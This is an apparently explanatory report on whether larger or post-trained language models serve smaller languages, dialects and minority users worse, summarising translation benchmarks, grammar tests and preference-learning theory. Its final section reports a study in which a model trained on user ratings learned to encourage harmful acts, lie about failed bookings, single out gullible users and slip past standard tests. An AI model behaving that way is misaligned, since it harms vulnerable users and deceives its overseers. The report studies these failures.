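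The *ATLAS* estimate also assumes that developers sample every language equally. Commercial models usually train on much more English than any other language. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English. If a developer makes such a model larger without changing the mixture, the formula doesn't show how the languages will share the extra capacity. The effect of training on languages together also varies. Training on two languages together worked better when they shared a writing system, and Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language tested.

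Results on finished models are mixed. *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test covering 91 languages, includes each question in its original language and in English translation. The table shows average accuracy on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics and physics questions.

| Models compared | Original language | English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B → 27B | 49.6% → 65.2% | 58.8% → 69.2% | 9.2 → 4.0 |
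| Qwen 3, 8B → 32B | 60.1% → 64.3% | 69.7% → 71.6% | 9.6 → 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 37.5% → 56.7% | 53.8% → 66.8% | 16.3 → 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse, 8B → 32B | 39.8% → 50.0% | 56.3% → 63.0% | 16.5 → 13.0 |
| Apertus, 8B → 70B | 39.7% → 41.4% | 48.9% → 50.6% | 9.2 → 9.2 |

In four of the five families, the larger model has a smaller gap, and in all five it is more accurate in the original languages. But a statistical analysis of the open-weight models found only a slight narrowing with size, and the estimate was too uncertain to show that size has any effect on the gap. Differences between families, such as their training text, may have hidden an effect that is visible when comparing models within a family.

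Three of the four commercial models tested did better on these questions in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English. The developers don't publish the models' sizes, so we can't attribute this to size, and errors in the machine translations may have lowered the English scores. But the results show that a gap in favour of English isn't inevitable.

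These averages can still hide languages that gain nothing from size. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, Gemma 3's Arabic score rose from chance level to 70.1% as the model grew from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Amharic scores across all the models tested ranged from 24% to 41%, and most stayed near chance regardless of size. The larger models are probably too weak in Amharic to benefit from their better reasoning.

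### Users whom the metric leaves out

All of these studies apply the same measure to every group. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that this is a problem. As a dataset or user base grows, it includes more communities, some of which want different things from a model, so the chosen metric is more likely to conflict with what one of them values. Training a model to score higher on that metric could then make it worse by that community's standard. For example, a writing assistant might get better at finishing business emails while becoming more of a nuisance to fiction writers.

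Good evidence supports the premise that people disagree. Diaz and Madaio cite surveys showing that values differ between and within countries, and studies in which people from different backgrounds disagreed about which comments were hateful. They also cite research in India, where fairness often depends on caste and religion, factors that measures designed in the West tend to overlook.

The claim that larger datasets contain more groups is also sound, but a larger sample can make a neglected group easier to study, if someone knows to look for it. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a community, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of missing it. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include some members, and a sample of 100,000 will include about 100, enough to measure roughly how well the model serves them. Diaz and Madaio reply that finding and studying such groups is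 often difficult, because communities form and dissolve, and some vulnerable people don't want anyone to collect data about them. User bases also don't grow by random sampling, since early adopters tend to resemble one another.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from more disagreement to worse results. People with different priorities may still benefit from the same improvement, such as fewer factual errors. Diaz and Madaio cite one case in which growth harmed a particular group. In a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues, models trained on a larger set of images were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. That is evidence that more data can make a model worse for some people, but not that it usually does.

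Newer studies test only part of the argument. Held and colleagues found that extra training text helped every variety of English about equally, which counts against the idea that more data inevitably widens gaps. But the extra text came from the same collections, so it didn't add new kinds of users. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) found that larger open-weight models resisted more harmful prompts overall but had wider gaps in how well they protected different demographic groups. One small model, however, combined strong protection with little disparity. Both studies measured every group by a single standard, with no input from the groups about what they wanted.

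In a direct test, each of several communities would choose its own criteria and use them to rate small and large versions of the same model. If a community rated the larger version lower even though its standard score was higher, that would support Diaz and Madaio's argument. Such a test would be hard to run for a product with users all over the world. Diaz and Madaio point out that the established ways of working through conflicts of values, such as town halls and focus groups, suit much smaller numbers of people.

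## Are speakers of smaller languages and dialects losing ground?

Translation is mostly improving for speakers of smaller languages, though it started from a low level. Newer language models preserve much more meaning in languages such as Guarani and Dzongkha than models from 2024 did, and the gap with German and French has narrowed. But post-training can make a model worse at grammar, and some models can solve mathematics problems posed in Arabic or Swahili only by working through them in English. Dialects are harder to judge because fewer tests include them.

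### Catching up in translation

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS, tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated English sentences into 29 languages and then translated them back into English. Three other language models compared the result with the original and scored how much of the meaning had survived, and these scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The main results use the 50 sentences that were hardest for four strong models. A typical failure is to lose information about who did what, as when "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed".

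The test starts from the same sentences for every language, so scores are comparable between languages, although errors in the two directions can sometimes cancel out. The researchers sorted the languages into three groups by their digital support and amount of web text. Over the period, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten least-resourced languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the best-resourced, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34.

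The least-resourced languages gained more than the best-resourced ones, even relative to how much room each had to improve. This comparison matters because a language that starts at 0.82 has little room to improve, which could make the others appear to catch up. The meaning lost in translation fell by 27% for the least-resourced languages (from 0.67 to 0.49) and by 17% for the best-resourced (from 0.18 to 0.15), though the least-resourced still lose more than three times as much as the best-resourced.

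A language's score depends heavily on how much text it has on the web. Across the 29 languages, the correlation between the average score and the logarithm of the language's share of a large web archive was 0.86. German averaged 0.88 over all the models, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani averaged about 0.3. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having very little web text. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese does well because it is an official EU language, which brings carefully translated documents and steady investment. If they are right, governments and developers can improve how models perform in a small language without waiting for its speakers to write more online.

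Some of the catching up comes from reasoning, a setting in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The trend uses each model's best setting, and reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons of the same model with and without it. The gains can be much larger in languages with fewer resources. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.5's average rose from 0.63 to 0.74 in the least-resourced languages and from 0.87 to 0.89 in the best-resourced.

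Reasoning costs more because providers charge for the extra text. A company that turns it off to save money may barely affect its German customers while making the product much worse in Dzongkha. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 show a similar pattern. GPT-5 reasons by default, and GPT-5.1 is not listed among the models that do. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the average score fell by 2 points on a 100-point scale for the best-resourced languages and by 28 points for the least-resourced.

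Speakers of some languages also pay more for the same service. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token. A character of Tigrinya costs 3.4 times as much as a character of English with Google's way of splitting text, and characters in the most expensive scripts cost 10 to 13 times as much with the Mistral and NVIDIA systems. These ratios overstate the difference for compact scripts, in which each character carries more meaning.

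### Version by version

The trend is based on different models from different companies, so it can't show whether a particular product got worse for anyone. But the full results include several successive versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table covers six updates that raised the average over all 29 languages, with reasoning turned off in both the old and new versions.

| Update | All 29 languages | 9 best-resourced | 10 least-resourced | Languages that fell | Of these, least-resourced |
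|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.38 → 0.54 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 → 5.4 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.54 → 0.57 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.63 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 9 | 5 |

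Every update raised the average score but lowered the scores of some languages. In total, 47 of the 174 scores fell. Falls were slightly less common among the least-resourced languages (14 of 60) than among the best-resourced (17 of 54). In the first update, the least-resourced languages gained about 16 points, while the best-resourced fell by one point.

The largest drops were from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning off, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.15 in Guarani and from 0.37 to 0.28 in Quechua. But with reasoning on, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 in both languages, and scores fell in only five of the 29 languages. A Guarani speaker could therefore have found the new version better or worse depending on a setting that the company running the product may have chosen.

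Most of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. Each score is an average over 50 sentences. If the change in score between versions has a standard deviation of 0.3 across sentences, which is a guess, the margin of error for one language is about ±0.08. Only the drops in Guarani and Quechua are larger than that, and chance alone would produce about four such drops in 174 comparisons. The choice of sentences may also have slightly disadvantaged GPT-5.4, because a version of it was one of the four models used to determine which sentences counted as hard.

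A change can also help one kind of user, such as a translator, and hurt another who works in the same language, such as a proofreader. As a second task, Burkert and colleagues had the models judge whether sentences were grammatical. Linguists had chosen sentences that models tend to misjudge, half of them correct. Turning on reasoning improved Grok 4.20's translation score by 0.085 but lowered its accuracy on grammar from 60% to 49%, about the same as guessing.

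### What post-training costs each language

Post-training data is mostly in widely used languages, so it could weaken what a model has learned about the others. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested this by comparing models in 101 languages before and after post-training.

Their test has 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "many details remain to be worked out" and "many details remains to be worked out". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. The table averages the results for the largest model in each of six families. The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures.

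| Amount of web text in the language | Languages | Accuracy before → after | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% → 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% | 2.6 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% → 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% | 1.6 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% → 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% | 1.3 |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% → 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% | 1.1 |

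The smallest languages lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but the largest share of their accuracy above 50%. By error count, the largest languages did worst, going from about 2 errors in 100 pairs to more than 5.

To see why the verdict changes, suppose a model knows the answer for a share k of the pairs and guesses the rest. It gets half of its guesses right, so its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1.

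After this correction for guessing, k falls from 30.6% to 25.1% for the smallest languages and from 95.7% to 89.0% for the largest. The largest languages still lose slightly more in percentage points, 6.7 compared with 5.6. The smallest lose more only as a share of what the model knew to begin with, 18% compared with 7%.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. The points show how many more mistakes a user will see, while the share shows how much of the model's knowledge of the user's language remains. Chen and Jumelet use the share and conclude that low-resource languages, those with little digital text, lose the most.

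Mid-sized languages lost more accuracy than the largest languages, both in points and as a share of their accuracy above chance. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, accuracy fell by 7.9 points (a 19% share) in Hebrew and by 3.0 points (6%) in English. The evidence that post-training widens a gap is therefore clearer for languages like Hebrew than for the smallest languages.

There is also some evidence that a model's knowledge of the smallest languages is more fragile. For each pair that a model got right before post-training, the researchers measured how strongly it had preferred the correct sentence. Weak preferences were more likely to flip. But even when preferences were equally strong, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the smallest languages as in the largest, across all six families. This is stronger evidence than the percentages in the table, although a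 strong preference may be less reliable in a language that the model has barely learned.

The size of the loss varied greatly between developers. Two Google models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, account for about three quarters of the average fall in the smallest languages. Gemma 4 lost 7.5 points in those languages, while Qwen 3.5 lost 0.6. Cohere designed TinyAya to cover many languages, and in that model the largest languages did worse than the smallest on every measure, losing 4.4 points compared with 0.3. Post-training doesn't have to hurt small languages most, but the developers have not published enough about their methods to explain the difference.

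Part of the measured loss may come from formatting rather than post-training. Chen and Jumelet gave the original models plain text, but for the post-trained models they placed each sentence inside a chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. A bare sentence is unusual there, so the template could have disturbed the probabilities, perhaps more in some languages than in others. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test the post-trained models on plain text as well.

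Two other results suggest that the models kept more knowledge than the table implies. Adding a short sentence in the language being tested, such as the German for "this is a sentence in German", raised the post-trained models' average from 78.3% to 80.6%, and low-resource languages gained the most. When the researchers asked the models directly which of two sentences was correct, accuracy averaged 70.1% before post-training and 69.6% after. Direct questions are closer to how people use a chatbot, but they also test whether a model can follow instructions. Post-training improves that ability, which could hide a loss of grammatical knowledge.

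The test covers only agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. The group of smallest languages includes Gothic, Hittite and others that nobody speaks today, so the group's average is a poor estimate of what living speakers experience.

### Solving the problem in another language

A model can answer correctly and still be of little use to someone who needs to follow the solution. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models 70 competition mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, with 16 attempts at each. They counted a problem as solved for the user if at least one attempt reached the right answer, finished properly and showed its reasoning in the requested language.

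| Language | Qwen3-4B: correct | Qwen3-4B: solved for the user | Qwen3-8B: correct | Qwen3-8B: solved for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Chinese | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 85.7% | 85.7% | 91.4% | 61.4% |
| Spanish | 91.4% | 1.4% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Arabic | 91.4% | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Swahili | 54.3% | 0% | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| Average of all ten non-English languages | 84.3% | 17.9% | 89.0% | 15.4% |

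Mathematical ability explains little of this gap. On Spanish and Arabic questions, both models found the right answer about as often as on English ones, but they nearly always reasoned in English. The number of speakers doesn't explain the gap either, since it was as large for Spanish as for Icelandic. Swahili speakers faced both this gap and more wrong answers.

Results for Russian users got worse even as average accuracy improved. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one raised average accuracy across the ten languages by almost five points, and accuracy in Russian by nearly six. But the share of Russian problems solved for the user fell by 24 points, because the larger model usually reasoned in English. The models are different sizes from the same family rather than successive versions, but a developer who switched to the larger one based on accuracy would have caused this loss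 without noticing it.

Asking a model to reason in another language seldom helped. When the researchers gave the smaller model a problem in English and asked it to reason in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, it never did.

They then tried to repair the smaller model by training it on worked solutions in six languages, then using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The table gives averages for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

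| Stage | Correct on one attempt | Reasoned in the requested language | Failed to finish | Solved for the user within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 35.7% |
| After training on worked solutions | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 84.6% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 81.7% |

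Training on worked solutions taught the model to reason in the user's language, but made it less accurate and more likely to get stuck repeating itself. The repetition increased only in the five languages other than English, where the share of attempts that failed to finish more than quadrupled. In English, that share fell from 6.8% to 3.2%.

The last two rows show that a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the harm. Both versions started from the same repaired model and ended up about equally accurate, but the one rewarded only for correct answers went back to English and lost most of the repair.

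Adding language to the reward took some care. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ℓ run from 0 to 1 according to how much of the reasoning is in the requested language. The researchers began with the reward

0.7C + 0.3ℓ,

which gives 0.3 to a wrong answer in perfect Arabic. The model learned to collect this credit, and wrong answers came to receive 44% to 82% of all the reward paid. They then switched to

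C × (0.7 + 0.3ℓ),

which gives a wrong answer nothing, a correct answer in English 0.7 and a correct answer in Arabic 1.

This matters to a pupil who needs to read the steps to learn the method, but it may not matter to an engineer who wants only the result. Li and colleagues judged the language of the reasoning, which many products hide or show only in summary. They also tested a single family of fairly small models on one kind of problem, so the percentages may not apply to larger commercial systems.

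### When English speakers lose

Speakers of major languages can lose ground too. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied models that operate other software, for instance to order food. If a customer asks in Spanish for "pan sin gluten", a model may choose the right function but enter "gluten-free bread", which a Spanish-language system can't match to anything.

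The researchers, who work at Amazon, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on Spanish examples of such requests. The share of requests it handled entirely correctly rose from 32% to 67%. They then checked whether the model could still do school mathematics.

| Language | Before | After training on Spanish examples | After reinforcement learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.8% | 62.2% | 70.4% |
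| Spanish | 75.2% | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| French | 77.6% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Japanese | 62.0% | 57.2% | 64.4% |
| Bengali | 50.4% | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| Average | 67.2% | 64.7% | 66.8% |

The English score fell by 8.6 points and the Japanese score by 4.8, while the Spanish and Bengali scores rose slightly. The average fell by 2.5 points, enough to give a developer some warning but not to show that English accounted for most of the loss. The test has 250 problems per language, so the fall in English is barely larger than chance could produce, and the other changes could easily be noise. Reinforcement learning left the English score almost unchanged, but the model trained that way handled only 55% of the requests correctly.

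The same study has a small example of an average rising while one language falls. The researchers trained a model on Spanish and tested how often it filled in the details in the user's language when the user wrote in Italian, Dutch or French. The average over the three rose from 45.6% to 57.9%, but Dutch fell from 55.2% to 53.3%. Anyone who saw only the average could have thought that all three had improved. The two-point drop may be chance, and reinforcement learning improved all three.

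### Dialects

Grammar tests can easily leave out dialect speakers. Burkert and colleagues chose languages with one widely accepted written standard, so that educated speakers would agree on which sentences are correct. They excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. This makes the grammar scores more reliable, but it also excludes many of the people whose writing differs most from models' training text.

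Varieties of English are the best studied. The work on relative scaling laws found that increasing model size widened the gap between US English and some of the others, and post-training may have a similar effect. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after post-training. Performance improved more on US English than on Indian or Nigerian English, so the gap widened even though neither of those varieties got worse. They also found that post-training improved performance in several languages other than English, while Chen and Jumelet later found that it weakened models' judgement of grammar. Both can be true because a model can get better at carrying out requests in a language while getting worse at telling its correct sentences from incorrect ones.

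A model can also get better at understanding a dialect while becoming more prejudiced against its speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and Standardised American English and asked about their writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

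## What happens to minority users when a model is trained on average approval?

Training a model on average approval can make it worse for a minority of users, because the training signal depends on how many people prefer an answer and hardly at all on how much the answer matters to them. Researchers have proved this in simplified settings and shown it with simulated users. There is less evidence from real products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that users had liked in trials, but nobody outside the company knows how it affected the most vulnerable users.

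### From choices to a reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if *a* leads by 1, and 95% if *a* leads by 3. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula to train the language model directly on the choices.

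A choice shows which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. Suppose answer X is worth +1 to 95% of users and −20 to the other 5%, while answer Y is worth 0 to everyone. If people always choose the answer they value more, X wins 95% of comparisons, and the reward model scores X higher than Y by ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. But the average value of X is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so users would be better off on average with Y.

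Real people are less consistent. Someone who barely prefers an answer chooses it less reliably than someone who strongly prefers it, so inconsistency gives some information about how strong a preference is. The last column of the table shows the results if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own values as the scores.

| Value of X to the 5% | Average value of X | X wins if people always choose what they value more | X wins if people are inconsistent |
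|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.945 | 95% | 71.8% |
| −5 | +0.70 | 95% | 69.5% |
| −20 | −0.05 | 95% | 69.5% |
| −100 | −4.05 | 95% | 69.5% |

When someone's choices are inconsistent, how often they reject X can show whether they dislike it slightly or strongly. But once they reject X almost every time, making it even worse for them hardly changes their choices, so those choices can't show whether X is strongly disliked or disastrous for them.

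Some datasets also record how strongly people prefer an answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether these ratings are informative in one such dataset, HelpSteer3. When several raters agreed on which answer was better, another rater was more likely to agree with them if their ratings were stronger. But this shows that the ratings reflect how clear-cut a choice is, which may differ from how much is at stake. For example, a rater who isn't in debt can still easily see which of two answers about debt is better.

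### An unintended voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. That is slightly better for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. The user's income is an example of "hidden context", the paper's term for something that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's data.

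When there is hidden context, a reward model provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. With two answers, this is majority rule, but with more, the result also depends on which other answers are in the data.

Suppose 60% of users rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data include only A and B, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If the data also include C, A still wins 60% on average, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now gets the higher reward, although most users prefer A. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this is a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that would beat every other one head to head. Here the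 weakness helps the minority, who prefer B to A, so training on average approval doesn't always favour the majority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across users' rankings. If one student's favourite answer helps them pay for college and another student's favourite saves them a moment's irritation, the two answers can therefore count equally.

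A reward model does rank answers by their average value under some conditions, such as when people's disagreements resemble random noise that is about the same for every answer. The Pell Grant answer doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree about it far more than about most answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the right ranking from choices alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in some settings.

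They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model wasn't given the criterion used for each pair. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method could also flag an answer such as X as one that people disagree about, but it couldn't show that the minority loses 20 points with X.

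### How far training can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value a training method can lose because it learns only from users' choices. Their measure, distortion, is the best possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and a number β sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. A user choosing between an answer worth 1 and one worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and almost always if β is 10.

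They prove that if each user makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, and about 5 when β is 10.

The proof relies on a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8% of users value answer A at 1 while everyone else values it at 0. The larger group values every other answer at 0.01, and the smaller group values them all at 0. The smaller group almost always chooses A, while the larger group rejects it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every answer wins half of its comparisons and the data can't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average value is about 0.048, five times that of any other answer.

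When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice this limit. In practice, training also has to keep the model close to its starting point, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The example that proves this is extreme, because almost all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model therefore fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the answers that the starting model does give. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can get when the comparisons match the model's usual answers.

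An alternative called Nash learning does reach the limit. It trains the model to give a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. But these results all describe worst cases, so they don't show how much value typical training loses.

Even a perfect score on this measure would not protect a minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, Y in the first example is worth 0.952 to everyone, while X is worth 1 to 95% of users and 0 to the rest, an average of 0.950. A method that chose X would have a ratio of only 1.003, although 5% of users would get the worst possible result. If X's harm to those users were 18 instead of 20, X would have a higher average than Y, and a method with a perfect score would choose it.

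Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found this kind of loss using real people's tastes. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one choice between two coffees for each person in the training data. They trained on the choices alone, then used other people's ratings to measure how much groups defined by features such as age, gender and coffee expertise would like the result. Two methods that served everyone the same mix of coffees raised average satisfaction compared with serving all four equally often, but lowered it for several of these groups.

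### Rewards that protect the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed training for the worst-off group instead of the average. To demonstrate the problem, they had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on both groups' choices. The table shows how often the reward model predicted those choices correctly. The last column, calculated from their figures, weights each group by its share of the users.

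| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The average is almost the same in the first and last rows, but accuracy for the minority falls from 70.4% to 42%. In the last row, the reward model usually prefers the answer that the minority rejects.

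The method first sorts users into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users' choices, and repeats. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated users correctly. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. Developers don't need labels such as age or nationality, but they must know which choices came from the same user and decide how many groups to look for.

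Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of groups, using a language model with 7 billion weights. For each group, GPT-4 used that group's preferences to judge how often the newly trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| Training | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 54% to 56% | 45% to 46% |
| One reward model, 1 to 1 | 54% to 56% | 52% to 54% |
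| Worst-off group first | 55% to 58% | 56% to 60% |

With a single reward model and a 10-to-1 majority, all three minorities got worse answers after training than before it. Protecting the worst-off group reversed this without visibly worsening the majority's answers. However, the new method seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gains two to eight points, but the test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

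*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that the method's answers scored worse for a minority as the minority's share of the data fell. This is probably because a small group makes too few choices to train a good reward model of its own. *APPA* (2026) also criticizes the method for giving weight only to the worst-off group at each training step, and instead gives every group some weight at every step.

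Separate reward models also don't fully solve the problem of intensity. If people always choose the answer they value more, one group always picks X and the other always picks Y. The two reward models then mirror each other, and neither shows that one group would gain 1 from X while the other would lose 20. Even with perfect information, protecting the worst-off group can deprive everyone else of more than it saves that group. If the 5% lost only 0.01 from X, the rule would still choose Y, and everyone else would give up a gain 100 times as large.

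*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to DPO. It builds on group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-served group. Each group has a weight that grows faster the worse the model predicts that group's choices, and groups with larger weights have more influence on the next update.

They tested the method on Gemma 2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary preference training, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Most of the extra weight went to the two countries the model had handled worst before this training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, which would mean that a group can be badly served even if it isn't small.

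The method requires each person's group to be identified in both the training data and the prompt. It also treats the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one, so it ignores minorities within a country. Ramesh and colleagues note that it offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that gives different answers to different groups, which can overlap. In the coffee test, it had lower distortion than Nash learning for every group. Its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often.

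They also tested it on six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which were rated by a language model playing the users. The worst-group figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for giving all six answers equally often. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, so in this case even ordinary training was much better than none. But the new method works only if the system knows which groups a user belongs to when it answers, and a model can use that information against the user.

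### Learning which users are easy to please

Developers can also train a model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers. These ratings are free and plentiful, but they show whether an answer pleased someone, not whether it was good for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from these ratings.

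The researchers started with an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained Llama to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from 128,000 different situations and covered therapy-like support, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

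In the first experiments, all the users gave feedback that a model could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Llama encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted support for these, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. These users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged their harmful wishes, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The descriptions of the other 98% implied that they were independent. Llama learned to tell the groups apart, encouraging the susceptible users while giving the others appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

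Standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language failed to detect this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. A likely reason is that the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The susceptible users liked the harmful answers, unlike the minority in the example with X and Y, which votes against the answer that harms it. So reporting approval separately for each group wouldn't have revealed the problem either, and basing rewards on the worst-off group's approval wouldn't help. Someone has to judge the answers directly instead of relying on users' approval.

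Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations Llama switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

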